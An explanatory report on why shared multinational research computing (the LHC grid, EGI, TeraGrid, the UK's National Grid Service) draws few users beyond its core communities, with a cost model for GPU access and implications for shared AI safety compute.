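# Why multinational shared computing struggles to attract users, and what that means for shared AI safety compute

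## Shared computing and joint governance: the basic ideas

In multinational shared computing, several countries, or institutions in several countries, pool their computers or computing budgets and run the result under joint rules. Since about 2000 it has taken the form of research grids, federated clouds and jointly bought supercomputers. Scientists keep some of these facilities busy around the clock, while others have charters, committees and catalogues but few users. Researchers and governments are now discussing shared facilities for AI safety research and for testing AI models, which will help only if people choose to use them.

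### What the computers do

People in this field measure compute, or processing capacity, in processor-hours. A CPU-hour (or core-hour) is one hour on one ordinary processor core. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work.

In high-throughput computing (HTC), a user has an enormous number of independent jobs. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, simulate and analyse each collision independently of the others. They can cut the work into jobs of a few hours, send them to any site with free processors, and rerun only the lost jobs if a site goes down. The main nuisance is moving the data.

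High-performance computing (HPC) means running one large job across tightly linked processors in a single machine. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives each processor a few of them. The air in each block affects the air in neighbouring blocks, so after every small step of simulated time the processors swap results and wait for the slowest. Inside a supercomputer, such a message takes a microsecond or two. Light takes about ten milliseconds to make a round trip through fibre between sites 1,000 kilometres apart, which is several thousand times as long, so processors split between those sites would spend most of their time waiting.

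Training a large AI model is like running the weather model. Each GPU works through its own slice of the data, the GPUs combine their corrections, and none can properly begin the next step until the combined correction arrives. Training therefore usually needs one machine, though engineers can make the sites communicate less often by letting each train alone for many steps before merging, and some have trained models across distant data centres this way. Running a finished model on thousands of separate test questions is HTC, provided the model fits on the machines at each site.

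Users' behaviour supports this distinction. *Survey and Analysis of Production Distributed Computing Infrastructures* (Katz, Jha and colleagues, 2011) reports how people used TeraGrid, a network of American supercomputing centres whose founders had expected people to run on several machines at once. In 2006, 850 users ran batch jobs on an individual machine, while ten ran tightly coupled jobs across sites.

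Besides the physical limits, scheduling makes it hard to run one job on two supercomputers. Both have to be free at the same moment, so the operators of busy machines must hold processors idle until then. HPC centres often have more work than they can fit, so they are reluctant to do this. Katz and colleagues make this point about DEISA, a European network of supercomputing centres that ran from 2004 to 2011 and had no service for booking several sites together. They attribute this to how the centres used their machines, not to the technology. HTC sites can fill the idle time with small jobs.

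### Four ways to share

In the simplest arrangement, a single university or national laboratory buys a cluster, sets the rules and gives accounts to outsiders. This requires no treaty, but the outsiders have no say in how the cluster is run, and the operator can withdraw their access.

A jointly owned machine sits at one site. LUMI, for example, is a supercomputer in Finland that a group of European countries and the EU paid for together. Its users deal with one system and one set of procedures, much as they would at a national centre. The difficulty falls on the owners, who must agree on who pays what and who gets how much machine time. Countries or institutions that govern a facility together form a consortium. The time and money they spend on agreeing, coordinating and reporting, and the delays this causes, are called governance overhead.

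In a federation, members keep their own machines and offer some of the capacity under common rules. The classic example is the research grid, a federation of research computers with common software that lets users at one site run jobs at others. Ian Foster and Carl Kesselman, two computer scientists who helped found the field, set a stricter test in *The History of the Grid* (2022). A grid must coordinate resources that no central body controls, use standard and open protocols, and deliver a nontrivial quality of service. They concede that no system of around 2011, the period their account covers, met all three criteria. The big science grids offered only limited service guarantees. Amazon's cloud provided far better service, but one company controlled it.

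Crossing domains takes work that a single operator never has to do. Middleware, the software between the user's program and the separate sites, has to handle identity, job submission and data transfer. Users from different institutions need shared access rights, so grids group them into a virtual organisation that the sites recognise as one body. The owners also have to reach agreements, which Foster and Kesselman describe as painfully negotiated. The Open Science Grid, an American HTC federation, owned no computers, yet according to Katz and colleagues its members took over a year to define how it would govern itself and then revisited the details about every two years.

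Supercomputing centres can federate too, with a more modest result. The DEISA partners each set aside about 5% of their national capacity, reviewed proposals together and sent each accepted project to the machine that suited it best. Most users then logged in to that machine directly, so for them DEISA pooled only the admission process.

The remaining option is a pooled budget, in which members put money into a common fund and rent capacity from a commercial cloud. Foster and Kesselman note that commercial clouds coordinate many machines without crossing administrative boundaries, so the fund's users in effect get one operator's cluster. If members buy from one supplier, they don't have to arrange interoperability, the ability of separately run systems to accept the same users, jobs and data without special adaptation. They still have to run a joint purchase and divide the capacity.

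### Why countries pool

Governments most readily cite scale as their reason for sharing computers. A leading machine costs more than many countries can justify alone, and Katz and colleagues observe that a supercomputer is hardly usable for leading-edge projects after about five years. This is a problem for a country that has only one, or none. If several countries buy machines at different times and share them, at least one is always fairly new. DEISA did this for its smaller members, and Katz and colleagues count it among the network's successes.

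Independence is another reason to build shared facilities. A country whose scientists rent all their computing from foreign companies depends on those companies' prices and terms, and on what their home governments allow them to sell. A shared domestic facility is partly insurance against losing that supply, so it can be worth having even in years when few people use it. This is a fair defence of some underused facilities, but only if they could take over the work when the foreign supply stopped.

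Some sciences have multinational users before they have a shared computing facility. The collider's physicists already worked in international teams, on data too large for any one site, so they looked for a way to federate hundreds of computing centres.

Governments also set up joint facilities for symbolic reasons. A joint facility lets ministers show that their region is cooperating or catching up, and the signing ceremony achieves this even if no researcher ever uses the facility. Katz and colleagues list politics, funding, infrastructure providers' wish to try out new technology, and expectations about who the users will be among the forces that shape these systems. Founders usually have several motives, but when the main one is symbolic, they have less reason to make applying for access quick.

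### What counts as adoption

Adoption means sustained use of a facility by the people its founders built it for. No single number measures adoption, and the numbers that facilities publish measure other things.

Membership counts the institutions or states that signed, so it measures political support and can grow even if nobody runs a job. Catalogue entries measure what providers offer, and sometimes show only that a provider filled in a form. Registered users are a better measure of use, but registration is only the first step. For 2006, Katz and colleagues list 850 single-machine users of TeraGrid and another 650 who were exploring the system or moving their programs to it. Some of those 650 will have stayed and others will not, but the total does not separate them.

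Hours consumed measure how much a system is used, but not by whom. In 2009 TeraGrid delivered about 700 million core-hours to about 4,800 users, an average of some 146,000 each. In the third quarter of that year, the top 24% of users took more than 80% of the resources, so a user in that group consumed, on average, over twelve times as much as a user outside it. The Open Science Grid had more than 30 user communities and more than 60 sites in late 2010, but physicists accounted for about 85% of its use. Both systems were busy, but that doesn't establish that they reached scientists in general, which is what matters for a facility with a broad mission.

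Hours used have two further weaknesses as a measure. They leave out unmet demand when a machine is full. DEISA's 2008 call, for example, drew requests for 134 million CPU-hours, and the accepted projects used 48 million. Hours used can also include work that would have happened anyway. The Open Science Grid distinguished "guaranteed" use, by communities that owned the machines, from "opportunistic" use of other members' spare capacity. A physics group that runs jobs on its own cluster through grid software adds to the grid's total without gaining any processors from sharing. The best measure would be repeat use by people who could have gone elsewhere, but facilities seldom publish it.

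### A simple model of the user's choice

Those people compare the shared facility with their outside option, the best computing they could get without it. Suppose that the outside option is renting GPUs from a commercial cloud. Let *p* be the rental price of a GPU-hour and *H* the number of hours the project needs. Let *A* be the access cost in staff time, which covers writing the application, obtaining credentials and adapting the program. Let *D* be what the project loses by waiting. If the shared facility charges nothing, it is the better choice when

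*p* × *H* > *A* + *D*

and the break-even point is *H* = (*A* + *D*) / *p*. If the facility charges a fee per hour, subtract the fee from *p*.

Foster and Kesselman call the need for users to manage their own digital certificates a major obstacle to grid adoption. They also report that differences in file systems, software versions and schedulers made it hard to move programs between sites.

Suppose, using invented round figures, that getting access to a free shared facility takes 60 staff hours at $80 an hour, or $4,800. The wait for an allocation, the facility's grant of computing time, is ten weeks, and each week of delay costs the project $1,000, or $10,000 in all. The total is $14,800. If renting costs $2.50 per GPU-hour, the free facility is cheaper only for projects that need more than 5,920 GPU-hours, about a month of non-stop work for a server with eight GPUs.

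Actual prices for 2026 depend on what is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals of Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October, while the median advertised rate that week was $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for the chip to $4.50 from 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, includes a price history that starts in 2023. The table keeps the $14,800 fixed and changes only the price.

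| H100 rental price | Dollars per GPU-hour | Break-even, GPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figure | 2.50 | 5,920 | none |
| Completed rentals, 16 October 2026 | 2.74 | 5,401 | EconoTimes |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 | 3.53 | 4,193 | EconoTimes |
| Nebius on-demand price from 1 October 2026 | 4.50 | 3,289 | TMTPost |
| Composite index, second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2,236 | SemiAnalysis |

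By March 2026 (the last row), the same index had fallen to $2.80, which raises the break-even point to 5,286 GPU-hours, more than double the 2023 figure. A free facility could have kept its service unchanged over those years and still lost a range of middle-sized projects to the rental market.

Delay makes up two thirds of the cost in the example. At $2.74, cutting the wait from ten weeks to two lowers the break-even point from 5,401 to about 2,480 GPU-hours, while halving the paperwork lowers it only to about 4,530. But the weekly cost of delay is the least certain number in the calculation, because a doctoral student with other work to do may lose almost nothing by waiting, while a team that has to test a model before its release date may lose the whole project.

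Renters sometimes wait too, so only the extra delay should count against the shared facility. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. The alternative was a year's contract, which SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) priced at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March, up from $1.70 the previous October. At that price, a single GPU costs about $20,600 for the full year, so a contract suits only people with steady work for the chip. If a renter needs four weeks to find on-demand capacity, the facility's ten-week wait adds only six weeks, and at $2.74 per GPU-hour the break-even point drops to about 3,940 GPU-hours. Shortages therefore help shared facilities, but only temporarily. By late 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

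Many people who work with AI never need to rent a GPU. They send text to a company's model and pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged during 2026 while GPU rental prices rose, and attributes the plunge to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. For someone who only needs to query a model, the rental side of the inequality has become very small, and a shared machine has little to offer. Someone who wants to train a model or examine its internal workings still has to pay for GPUs.

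The model assumes that every project pays the full entry cost, so it understates the value of shared facilities to repeat users. If a group pays the $14,800 once and then runs five projects, each project needs only about 1,080 GPU-hours at $2.74 for the group to recover that cost. Large, long-lived collaborations can spread the entry cost this way, but a small laboratory with one project has to recover all of it from that project.

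It also assumes that the user is free to choose, which is often not the case. Law or contract may forbid sending patient records to a commercial cloud or to a machine in another country, which rules out that option whatever its price. A company that lends out an unreleased AI model may insist on a particular building with particular guards, which could rule out both a cloud and a loose federation. Some machines can hardly be rented at all. A scientist who needs thousands of tightly linked GPUs for three days may find no supplier willing to sell so short a booking, and so has no market price to weigh against the wait for a shared supercomputer.

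## The Large Hadron Collider's grid and the European Grid Infrastructure

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have almost no alternative to shared computing. Four international collaborations, ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb, each run a detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that operates the collider. Only they have the data, which they store and process on the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), a federation of computing centres that CERN coordinates. The European Union also paid to open much of the same grid to all sciences, under an organisation now called EGI, after the European Grid Infrastructure. Scientists in other fields did join, but physicists still use almost all of the computing time.

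### Tiers and pledges

CERN started by assessing demand, with a review of the experiments' computing needs launched in 2000. Its Council approved a grid project in September 2001, eight years before the first collisions. Both dates come from a March 2004 draft of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2004) for LCG, as the grid was then called. The funders later signed a revised version, so some details may have changed.

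The draft sorts centres into tiers by what they promise. Tier-0 is CERN's own centre, which stores the raw detector data, does a first reconstruction of the collisions and sends copies to the regional centres. Tier-1 centres have mass storage and round-the-clock staff, and commit to keeping master copies of the data for the collider's lifetime. There were 11 in October 2007, according to CERN's *Status of Resources and Financial Plan* (2007). Tier-2 centres mainly simulate collisions. They also run day and night, but their staff don't have to respond to crashes at short notice, so a university physics department can contribute a cluster without hiring night staff.

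Each centre pays its own costs, pledges processing and storage for the current year, and gives its plans for the next four. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the centres promise only their best efforts within their funding.

The experiments request capacity, and a Computing Resources Scrutiny Group examines the requests. According to WLCG's *Collaboration Board (CB)*, the Computing Resources Review Board, where the funding agencies sit with the managements of CERN and the experiments, makes the decisions. It meets every April and October. The board is large, partly because some countries have several funders. Belgium sent two agencies to the October 2007 meeting, according to CERN's *Minutes of the 12th Resources Review Board Meeting* (2007). For each meeting, CERN compares what the experiments need with what the centres have pledged.

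Under the draft, a centre that misses its pledge pays no fine. Each spring the collaboration reports what each centre pledged, what it made available and what the experiments used, and a centre gets credit only for what it made available. If missed pledges leave too little capacity for the approved requests, the review board looks for more contributions or makes the experiments cut and rank their requests. The experiments therefore carry the risk, and the pressure on a centre that misses its pledge comes from its funder having to face the other funders.

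The draft is much stricter about data. A centre may not reduce its pledged storage until it has arranged for other centres to take the files, and one that leaves must keep its data accessible for at least 12 months. This makes sense for high-throughput work, because another site can make up lost processor time but may be unable to replace a lost master copy.

New capacity already has an intended user when it joins the grid. WLCG's *Memorandum of Understanding* instructs a centre that wants to join to first approach the experiment it hopes to support and discuss what that experiment needs. The centre signs only after that discussion, and WLCG then starts to monitor it and publish its availability. Small sites can join together and count as one member. Members also receive credit in the experiments' scientific papers, which matters a good deal to physics departments, under clauses reproduced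 in Law Insider's *Common use of PARTIES TO THIS MOU Clause in Contracts*.

Running the grid takes many committees. The presentation *WLCG MoU Annexes* (Jones, 2022) lists a collaboration board of all members, an oversight board that meets about four times a year, a management board that supervises the work, and a deployment board on which each country has one vote however many centres it runs. Signing the memoranda of understanding was also slow. In October 2007, Finland, Norway and Sweden had still not signed for the Tier-1 centre they share. CERN's *Status of Resources and Financial Plan* (2011) reports that two more memoranda were still being signed in April 2011, after the collider had started.

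Jones calls the memorandum "almost 'sacred text'", because changing its main body would mean asking every party to sign again. WLCG changes the annexes instead. Members are supposed to review the annexes every year, but when Jones gave his presentation in November 2022, the annexes still included a deployment schedule for 2006 to 2008. WLCG's *Sample MoU* lists that schedule as archived, and shows that the collaboration board approved new versions of three other annexes in May 2024. The minutes of that meeting (WLCG, 2024) show that members were still discussing whether a proposed technical board should be closed, given how well the open deployment board had worked as a forum.

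### One job, from login to result

The many boards take up the time of funders and site managers, but physicists who submit jobs never deal with them, so the boards are unlikely to put users off.

Around 2010, many European sites ran middleware called gLite. To use the grid, a CMS physicist at the University of Split, in Croatia, first needed a digital certificate, a file that tied her name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issued it after someone had checked her identity document. The certificate proved who she was but didn't entitle her to any computing. Every site installed the same list of trusted authorities, so a site in another country could accept her certificate without contacting anyone in Croatia.

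Next she joins the CMS virtual organisation. A CMS manager approves her, and a membership service called VOMS records her groups and roles. Each site decides which virtual organisations to admit, and those organisations choose their own members. Katz and colleagues count about 13,000 users and 300 sites in the European grid of that time. If every user had needed an account at every site, administrators would have managed about 3.9 million accounts.

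On a working day she creates a proxy, a temporary certificate that typically expires after twelve hours, and VOMS adds a signed statement of her CMS roles. She sends the proxy with her job but not her long-term key, so a thief who copies the proxy at a distant site can impersonate her only until it expires.

She then writes a short description of the job, giving the program to run, the memory it needs and the logical names of the input files, which identify the files but not their locations. Middleware called the Workload Management Service reads the description, looks up the files in a catalogue of the sites that hold copies, and checks an index in which sites list their machines. It then rules out sites that don't admit CMS and picks one that suits the job, say a university centre in Italy.

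At the Italian centre, a gateway machine checks the proxy against the list of trusted authorities, reads her CMS membership, maps her to a local account and passes the job to the centre's own scheduler. The job queues alongside others under priorities that the centre sets. When its turn comes, it loads the CMS software, reads the collision data from storage in the same building, writes its output and enters the new file in the catalogue. She retrieves a small file of results and logs, and the bulky data never travel to Split. The centre records the processor time under CMS, and EGI adds up these records to get its CPU-hour totals.

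Much can go wrong with a grid job. Open Science Grid, the American counterpart, runs jobs for the same experiments, and Pordes, Altunay and colleagues (2008) warn new users in *New Science on The Open Science Grid* that some of its machines will be out of reach at any given time. The experiments dealt with these problems themselves. ATLAS wrote PanDA, which resubmits failed jobs automatically. PanDA first sends a small pilot job to a site to check that the machine works, and the pilot then fetches the real work from a central queue. If the machine is broken, usually only the pilot fails, and the physicist's analysis runs elsewhere.

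Users still found certificates awkward, and EGI has since been moving to tokens, which are short-lived electronic passes that researchers can get by logging in with a university account.

### Why the physicists came

The break-even formula for users who can rent computing elsewhere hardly applies to this physicist. She can't rent a cloud instead, because the data are on the grid and only collaboration members may use them. Her alternative is to drop the analysis, and losing a few days to certificates will not make her do that.

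The collaborations' computing staff also do most of the work needed to use the grid. They adapt the software once, test it on the sites and hide the differences between sites from users. Europe and the United States built separate grids with partly different software, but the experiments' programs could use both without the physicist noticing. In 2008 the experiments were already running more than 300,000 jobs a day, according to Pordes and colleagues.

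Physics institutes also maintain much of the software. According to the *Collab Act*, an agreement between EGI and WLCG, these institutes work mainly on what WLCG needs, and other sciences have benefited from the results. Under the agreement, the institutes help other communities as far as their resources allow, and a community that needs guaranteed support must make a special arrangement. When a tool breaks, physicists can turn to colleagues who have the same problem, but an oceanographer has to hope that the physicists' fix also works for her.

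Funders had their own reasons to stay. Each centre pays its own costs, so a national agency's money buys machines and salaries at home, and the members have no shared budget to fight over. According to EGI's impact report for CERN (EGI, 2025), CERN's own centre supplied 2.09 billion CPU-hours that year, about a quarter of the total for EGI's HTC sites. Much of the money that paid for the other sites might never have gone to machines in Geneva. All of CERN's hours went to the four LHC experiments, with CMS using 34% and ALICE 32%.

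None of this proves that a federation was the most efficient design, because the physicists would have used a single giant centre just as consistently if the data had been there. Their steady use of the grid is evidence that the data and the funding were well arranged, but weak evidence of whether other scientists would choose a grid.

### Opening the grid to everyone

The EU explored that question early through its DataGrid project, which built a prototype between 2001 and 2004. A series of projects called Enabling Grids for E-science (EGEE) then turned the prototype into a working service. By EGEE's last years, the grid had about 140,000 processor cores in about 50 countries. Its 13,000 users included chemists, astronomers and life scientists, and some of its applications came from archaeology and civil protection.

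EGEE depended on a series of short-term EU grants. In 2010 its members replaced it with EGI, which has a permanent coordinating body, the EGI Foundation, in Amsterdam. National providers, initially more than 35, took over the job of monitoring sites and following up faults from EGEE's regional centres. EGI also decided to support several families of middleware, because communities had different needs and some countries preferred a particular system for nontechnical reasons. Katz and colleagues expected most of the larger sites to run more than one.

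Giving scientists formal access to a grid was easier than getting them to use it. Pordes and colleagues, writing about the American Open Science Grid, say that moving a person or group from local machines to a distributed system takes months or years of continual support. Users have to give up predictable response times, learn to think in terms of total throughput, and move their data to and from remote sites. The grid's staff therefore worked beside individual scientists for several days to several months.

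This worked when the problem was easy to split up. Catherine Blake, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, wanted to analyse the structure of millions of sentences from research papers. This would have taken several years on her group's desktop computers, but took less than thirty hours on the grid. Andrew Schultz, a computational chemist, was using the grid regularly within two weeks of hearing of it, and was running on more than ten sites within two months. But each new group needed staff time, whereas the physicists had their own computing teams.

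EGI's council now has 28 members: 21 countries, five international research organisations and two institutional representatives. The EGI Foundation's income was €8.73 million in 2025, according to EGI's annual report. Grants supplied 60% of it, commercial contracts 22% and members' fees only 16%, so the permanent body still depends mostly on project money. These figures exclude the cost of the computers, which the national providers pay for.

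The Foundation's spending of €8.61 million comes to roughly a tenth of a euro cent for each of about 8 billion HTC hours. That average is low because physicists and astronomers use most of the hours, about 98% in 2024. If that share held in 2025, everyone else used some 160 million hours, and the same spending comes to 5.4 cents for each of those hours. This overstates the overhead, since much of the money pays for research and software development. The €742,000 that EGI books as core services comes to about half a cent for each of the same 160 million hours.

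Members' fees are only loosely related to the processor hours their centres supply. Croatia paid €28,750 for 2025, according to EGI's report on the country (EGI, 2025). CERN's report gives a fee of €86,250 for 2024, exactly three times as much, but CERN's centre delivered about 132,000 times as many hours. The two Croatian centres together supplied 15,813 hours, which a single server with 64 cores could produce in just over ten days. Croatia's fee buys a seat on the council and lets its researchers use other members' sites, rather than paying for processor time. The researchers also benefit from common monitoring and security work. EGI counts fewer than 200 of them as users.

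### Who uses EGI

EGI reports about 8 billion HTC CPU-hours for 2025, of which CMS used the most. EGI's cloud service, where users run their own virtual machines instead of sending jobs to a queue, delivered 43 million, about half a percent as much. The HTC sites are busy. EGI's country reports list 1,243,400 processor cores, which could supply at most 10.9 billion hours a year, and the 8 billion used is nearly three quarters of that.

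Some of EGI's other figures are inconsistent with each other. The table compares the 2025 totals with those in EGI's annual report for 2024 and shows the recalculated change.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change stated by EGI | Change recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, annual report | 116,000 | 163,000 | +41% | +41% |
| Users, country reports | 116,000 | 150,000 | +29% | +29% |
| HTC CPU-hours | 7.4 billion | 8 billion | +8% | +8% |
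| Jobs | 402 million | 351 million | −12% | −13% |
| Cloud CPU-hours | 62.7 million | 43 million | −19% | −31% |
| Open-access papers, country reports | 2,839 | 2,300 | none | −19% |

The two user totals start from the same base and differ by 13,000, so EGI must have counted 2025 in two ways or at two different times. The cloud figure is harder to explain, because a fall of 19% to 43 million would need a 2024 total of about 53 million. EGI may have revised the old total, or it may have attached the wrong percentage, since papers also fell by 19%. Until EGI explains the difference, 31% is the safer figure for the fall in cloud use because it follows from two published totals.

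EGI reports that use of its cloud fell 24% in 2024 and attributes this to the end of several schemes that had paid for researchers to use sites in other countries. It expected to increase that support in 2025, but use fell again. EU-funded projects accounted for 39% of cloud hours in 2024. The two largest users, AI4EOSC and iMagine, both built AI tools for scientists and together used 19.2 million hours, nearly a third of the total. iMagine ended in 2025. Demand from projects like these rises and falls with grant funding, whereas the LHC experiments run for decades.

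Physicists and astronomers made up only 12% of EGI's users in 2024, or about 14,000 people, but they averaged some 520,000 CPU-hours each. The other 102,000 users averaged about 1,450, which is less than four days on a 16-core machine. EGI now has about as many physics users as EGEE had users in all fields around 2010, and nearly all the growth in user numbers since then has come from outside physics.

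Most of these newcomers use the grid only through web portals. A biologist uploads a protein structure and asks for a prediction, and the portal submits the grid jobs under its own credential. EGI counts users by community, which allows a rough estimate of the split between portal users and others. In 2024, WeNMR, a group of structural biology portals, had 51,500 registered users, and Sweden's bioinformatics infrastructure NBIS had 33,600. Together they made up 73% of the total. The four LHC experiments, whose members use the grid through their own job systems, had about 11,900, or 10%.

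EGI's user numbers for its portals are unreliable. For NBIS, its 2024 annual report gives 33,600 registered users in one place and about 376,000 users worldwide in another, while its 2025 report gives just over 7,300 people using the NBIS platforms that year. The 2024 report also lists 10,100 registered users for ENVRI, a group of environmental research facilities, and elsewhere gives more than 10,200 visits to ENVRI's data portal. Part of the reason is that EGI, which had 196 virtual organisations at the end of 2025, collects their numbers from membership registers, the portals' own software and interviews with coordinators, so the total may mix registered members with active users.

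Paper counts have a similar problem. EGI credits Croatia with 1,370 supported publications in 2025, but the papers it lists for each community add up to 274. Of those, 135 come from CMS, and EGI lists the same 135 under CERN.

### EGI's case for itself

EGI bases its case on the services it provides rather than on computing hours. It describes its job as holding the federation together with shared policies, identity services and support, and building the platforms scientists use to reach the computers. Its login service, Check-in, lets researchers reach services at many sites with their own institution's account. Coastal forecasters, satellite data users and the biodiversity network LifeWatch have adopted Check-in, and ENVRI's single login runs on it. EGI also co-ordinates security across the sites and supplies parts of the European Open Science Cloud, a separate EU scheme.

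Some of EGI's best examples use little computing. The University of Innsbruck uses 500 gigabytes of EGI storage to share interview data between Austria and Germany in compliance with EU privacy law. Euro-BioImaging, a network of microscopy facilities, ran ten courses in 2025 for more than 200 people on remote desktops hosted by EGI. One instructor praised the desktops because students no longer lost class time installing software. These uses are not failures just because their CPU-hours would be negligible compared with what CMS uses in a single day.

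WeNMR is a stronger example because it draws on 23 sites across the federation, in Europe, Asia and Latin America. It has had a service agreement with EGI since 2016. The structural biologists who use it own few of those machines, so sharing gives them capacity they would otherwise lack. EGI's accounts also show that WeNMR used more cloud computing than any other community in 2025, now that the large AI projects have faded.

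Any commercial cloud could host the small examples, such as a few remote desktops or 500 gigabytes of files. EGI's advantage must then lie in its free capacity, the staff who help set things up, and the trust that comes from dealing with public institutions under European law. These advantages are real, but a grant could buy much of the same help without a federation. EGI also received only 42 applications through its access calls in 2025, although its potential users include most of European science.

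In its plan for 2026 to 2030, EGI makes cross-border access one of its three priorities and promises to address the funding rules and policies that hinder it. A national centre that gives computing hours to a foreign chemist still has to justify the expense to its own ministry. The LHC experiments avoided this problem because every funder's own physicists belonged to the collaborations that used the machines.

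## TeraGrid and the UK's e-science grid: what users reported

Cross-border funding rules explain part of EGI's difficulty in attracting new users, but research grids inside a single country had trouble attracting them too. TeraGrid served researchers in the United States, and the National Grid Service (NGS) served researchers in the UK. Neither had to reconcile the laws or budgets of several governments, so their users' complaints show the problems that federation causes even within one country. Four teams interviewed about 260 people in total, mostly about these two grids and the software that ran them.

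### Two national programmes

TeraGrid began in 2001, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research, paid four sites to run near-identical clusters as one system. A dedicated optical network linked the clusters, and NSF wanted grid software to make them look like a single machine. NSF then added sites through competitions, and in 2005 it committed another $150 million over five years. By June 2006 there were nine sites, which had not chosen one another as partners. Researchers applied for allocations and paid nothing for the time they received.

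NSF also paid for an outside evaluation, which Zimmerman and Finholt (2008) of the University of Michigan published as *Report from the TeraGrid Evaluation Study, Part 1*. They collected most of their data between June 2006 and May 2007. Their 86 interviewees were 26 researchers who used TeraGrid, 27 people who were building web portals to it, 26 staff members from the sites, four outside experts and three researchers who used other supercomputers. They also sent a survey to a random sample of 595 users, and 52% (about 310) replied.

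The UK's e-science programme also dates from the early 2000s. It paid for research that relied on shared computers and data, and for the NGS, which gave academics access to clusters at several institutions. By late 2006 its funders wanted to know how to increase use of the country's shared research computing more than tenfold by 2010. To find out, Newhouse, Schopf and colleagues (2007) met 45 people from over 30 projects for their *Study of User Priorities for e-Infrastructure for e-Research (SUPER)*. A second project, e-Uptake, covered more than 50 researchers and more than 50 intermediaries, such as university computing staff. Voss, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues report its results in *Adoption of e-Infrastructure Services*.

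### Few people wanted to run one job at several sites

TeraGrid's first application guidelines followed the founders' plan and favoured large jobs split across the four clusters. Hardly anyone had a program that could run that way, so few people applied. Administrators then changed the guidelines to let people request time on one machine, and most users did that from then on.

The 2006 counts of single-machine and cross-site users are rough. In the talk *TeraGrid Usage Modalities*, Katz, TeraGrid's director of science, calls the data collection "piecemeal at best" and says it included some guessing. Still, no plausible error would close a gap of 85 to one.

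The delay in sending messages between distant sites was only one obstacle. Some groups had spent years on a program, and the professor in charge might not know it well enough to redesign it because graduate students had written much of it. Others used commercial packages they weren't allowed to change. Running at three sites at once meant dealing with three job schedulers, often by phone and email. Many researchers also preferred to stay on one machine so they could rule out a change of computer if a result looked strange.

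The original plan worked for a few people. George Karniadakis, an applied mathematician at Brown University, wanted to simulate the entire human arterial tree, which needed more shared memory than any one machine had. His group adapted its program to tolerate the delays between sites and ran single jobs across several sites. In the UK, only one of the groups that Newhouse and colleagues met had a pressing need to reserve several machines at the same time, and its improvised arrangements were already working.

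One TeraGrid staff member called such reservations "a wonderful goal for the 5 people who care about it". Many staff wanted a tool that would run a job on the first suitable machine to come free, and they were frustrated that TeraGrid had not built one. The LHC experiments did this with their own software, but their jobs could run almost anywhere. TeraGrid's heaviest users had tuned their programs to particular machines, so it is unclear how many of them would have used the tool.

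Users did value the links between sites for moving data. A chemist told Zimmerman and Finholt that being able to move huge data sets quickly between computers had been invaluable. About five of the sites also offered nearly the same software environment, so the chemist's group could move a program between them with almost no changes. The group had to start afresh at each of the Department of Energy's centres. In the UK, the biggest concern that Newhouse and colleagues heard was how to store and share large sets of files. Many groups had tried the Storage Resource Broker for this, but it was hard for a single project to install and maintain.

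### Queues, and how users got round them

The TeraGrid users surveyed and interviewed complained most often about how long their jobs took to start. Waits of more than a week were not unusual, and if a job failed, the user had to queue again. One user of a Cray supercomputer in Pittsburgh got the most work done by submitting many one-hour jobs, because these went through the queue much faster than eight-hour ones. The user had written software to manage them.

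Other users asked for fewer processors than they needed. One explained that if twice as many processors meant waiting three times as long, you would get more science done with the smaller number. Suppose a job waits *w* days for a given number of processors and then runs for *r* days. With twice as many processors it waits 3*w* days and, if the program speeds up perfectly, runs for *r*/2 days. The bigger request finishes first only when

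3*w* + *r*/2 < *w* + *r*

which simplifies to *r* > 4*w*. If the shorter wait is one day, doubling the processors is worthwhile only for a job that would otherwise run for more than four days. For shorter jobs, users had good reason to avoid the large runs that NSF had bought the machines for.

The sites could have shortened the waits by granting less time than the machines could supply. A staff member said this was the only way to give people really good service, but that a site with $10 million invested in a machine couldn't afford to leave it idle. Sites counted high utilisation as success, even though it contributed to the waits, which were their users' main complaint.

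In the simple model of the user's choice, the delay *D* is a single wait for an allocation, but TeraGrid's users waited again for every job. Because a group still faces delays after it gains access, using that access for several projects helps it less than the model suggests.

Most users put up with TeraGrid's difficulties because they had few alternatives. "You almost have to have desperate people," one staff member said of supercomputing. In the survey, slightly fewer than half found TeraGrid easy to use, but 91% agreed that they needed supercomputing to answer their research questions. Only half had high-performance computing at their own institution, and 14% had access to a state or regional facility.

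The heaviest users were also the best equipped to cope with the difficulties. In the first quarter of 2007, 20 of the 879 lead researchers with allocations accounted for almost two thirds of the use. One large physics project needed at least two people just to manage its computing time, and a small laboratory has no staff to spare for that. One of them knew the physics, and another handled job submission, data and accounts.

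Newcomers also ran into many smaller problems. They received login details for all nine sites, including sites where they had no account, and emails about maintenance on machines they didn't use. The evaluators asked one applicant for a starter allocation to keep notes. The request could be as short as a paragraph, but he couldn't find an overview of the process or an example of a successful proposal, and he struggled with the eligibility rules and the online form.

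### Partners who were also rivals

NSF funded each TeraGrid site separately, and the sites had to cooperate while bidding against each other for NSF's next machines. One staff member described weighing what was best for TeraGrid against what was best for the home site, knowing that the credit for a success might go to the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, which led the coordinating group. That group couldn't give the sites orders because it didn't control their main funding.

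This affected the common software package that every site was supposed to install so that users would find the same tools everywhere. A mid-2006 upgrade, which one participant called a fiasco, significantly delayed some users' work. For the next version, TeraGrid split the package into kits and required sites to install only the core one. This was easier for the sites, but users could no longer count on finding every tool at each one.

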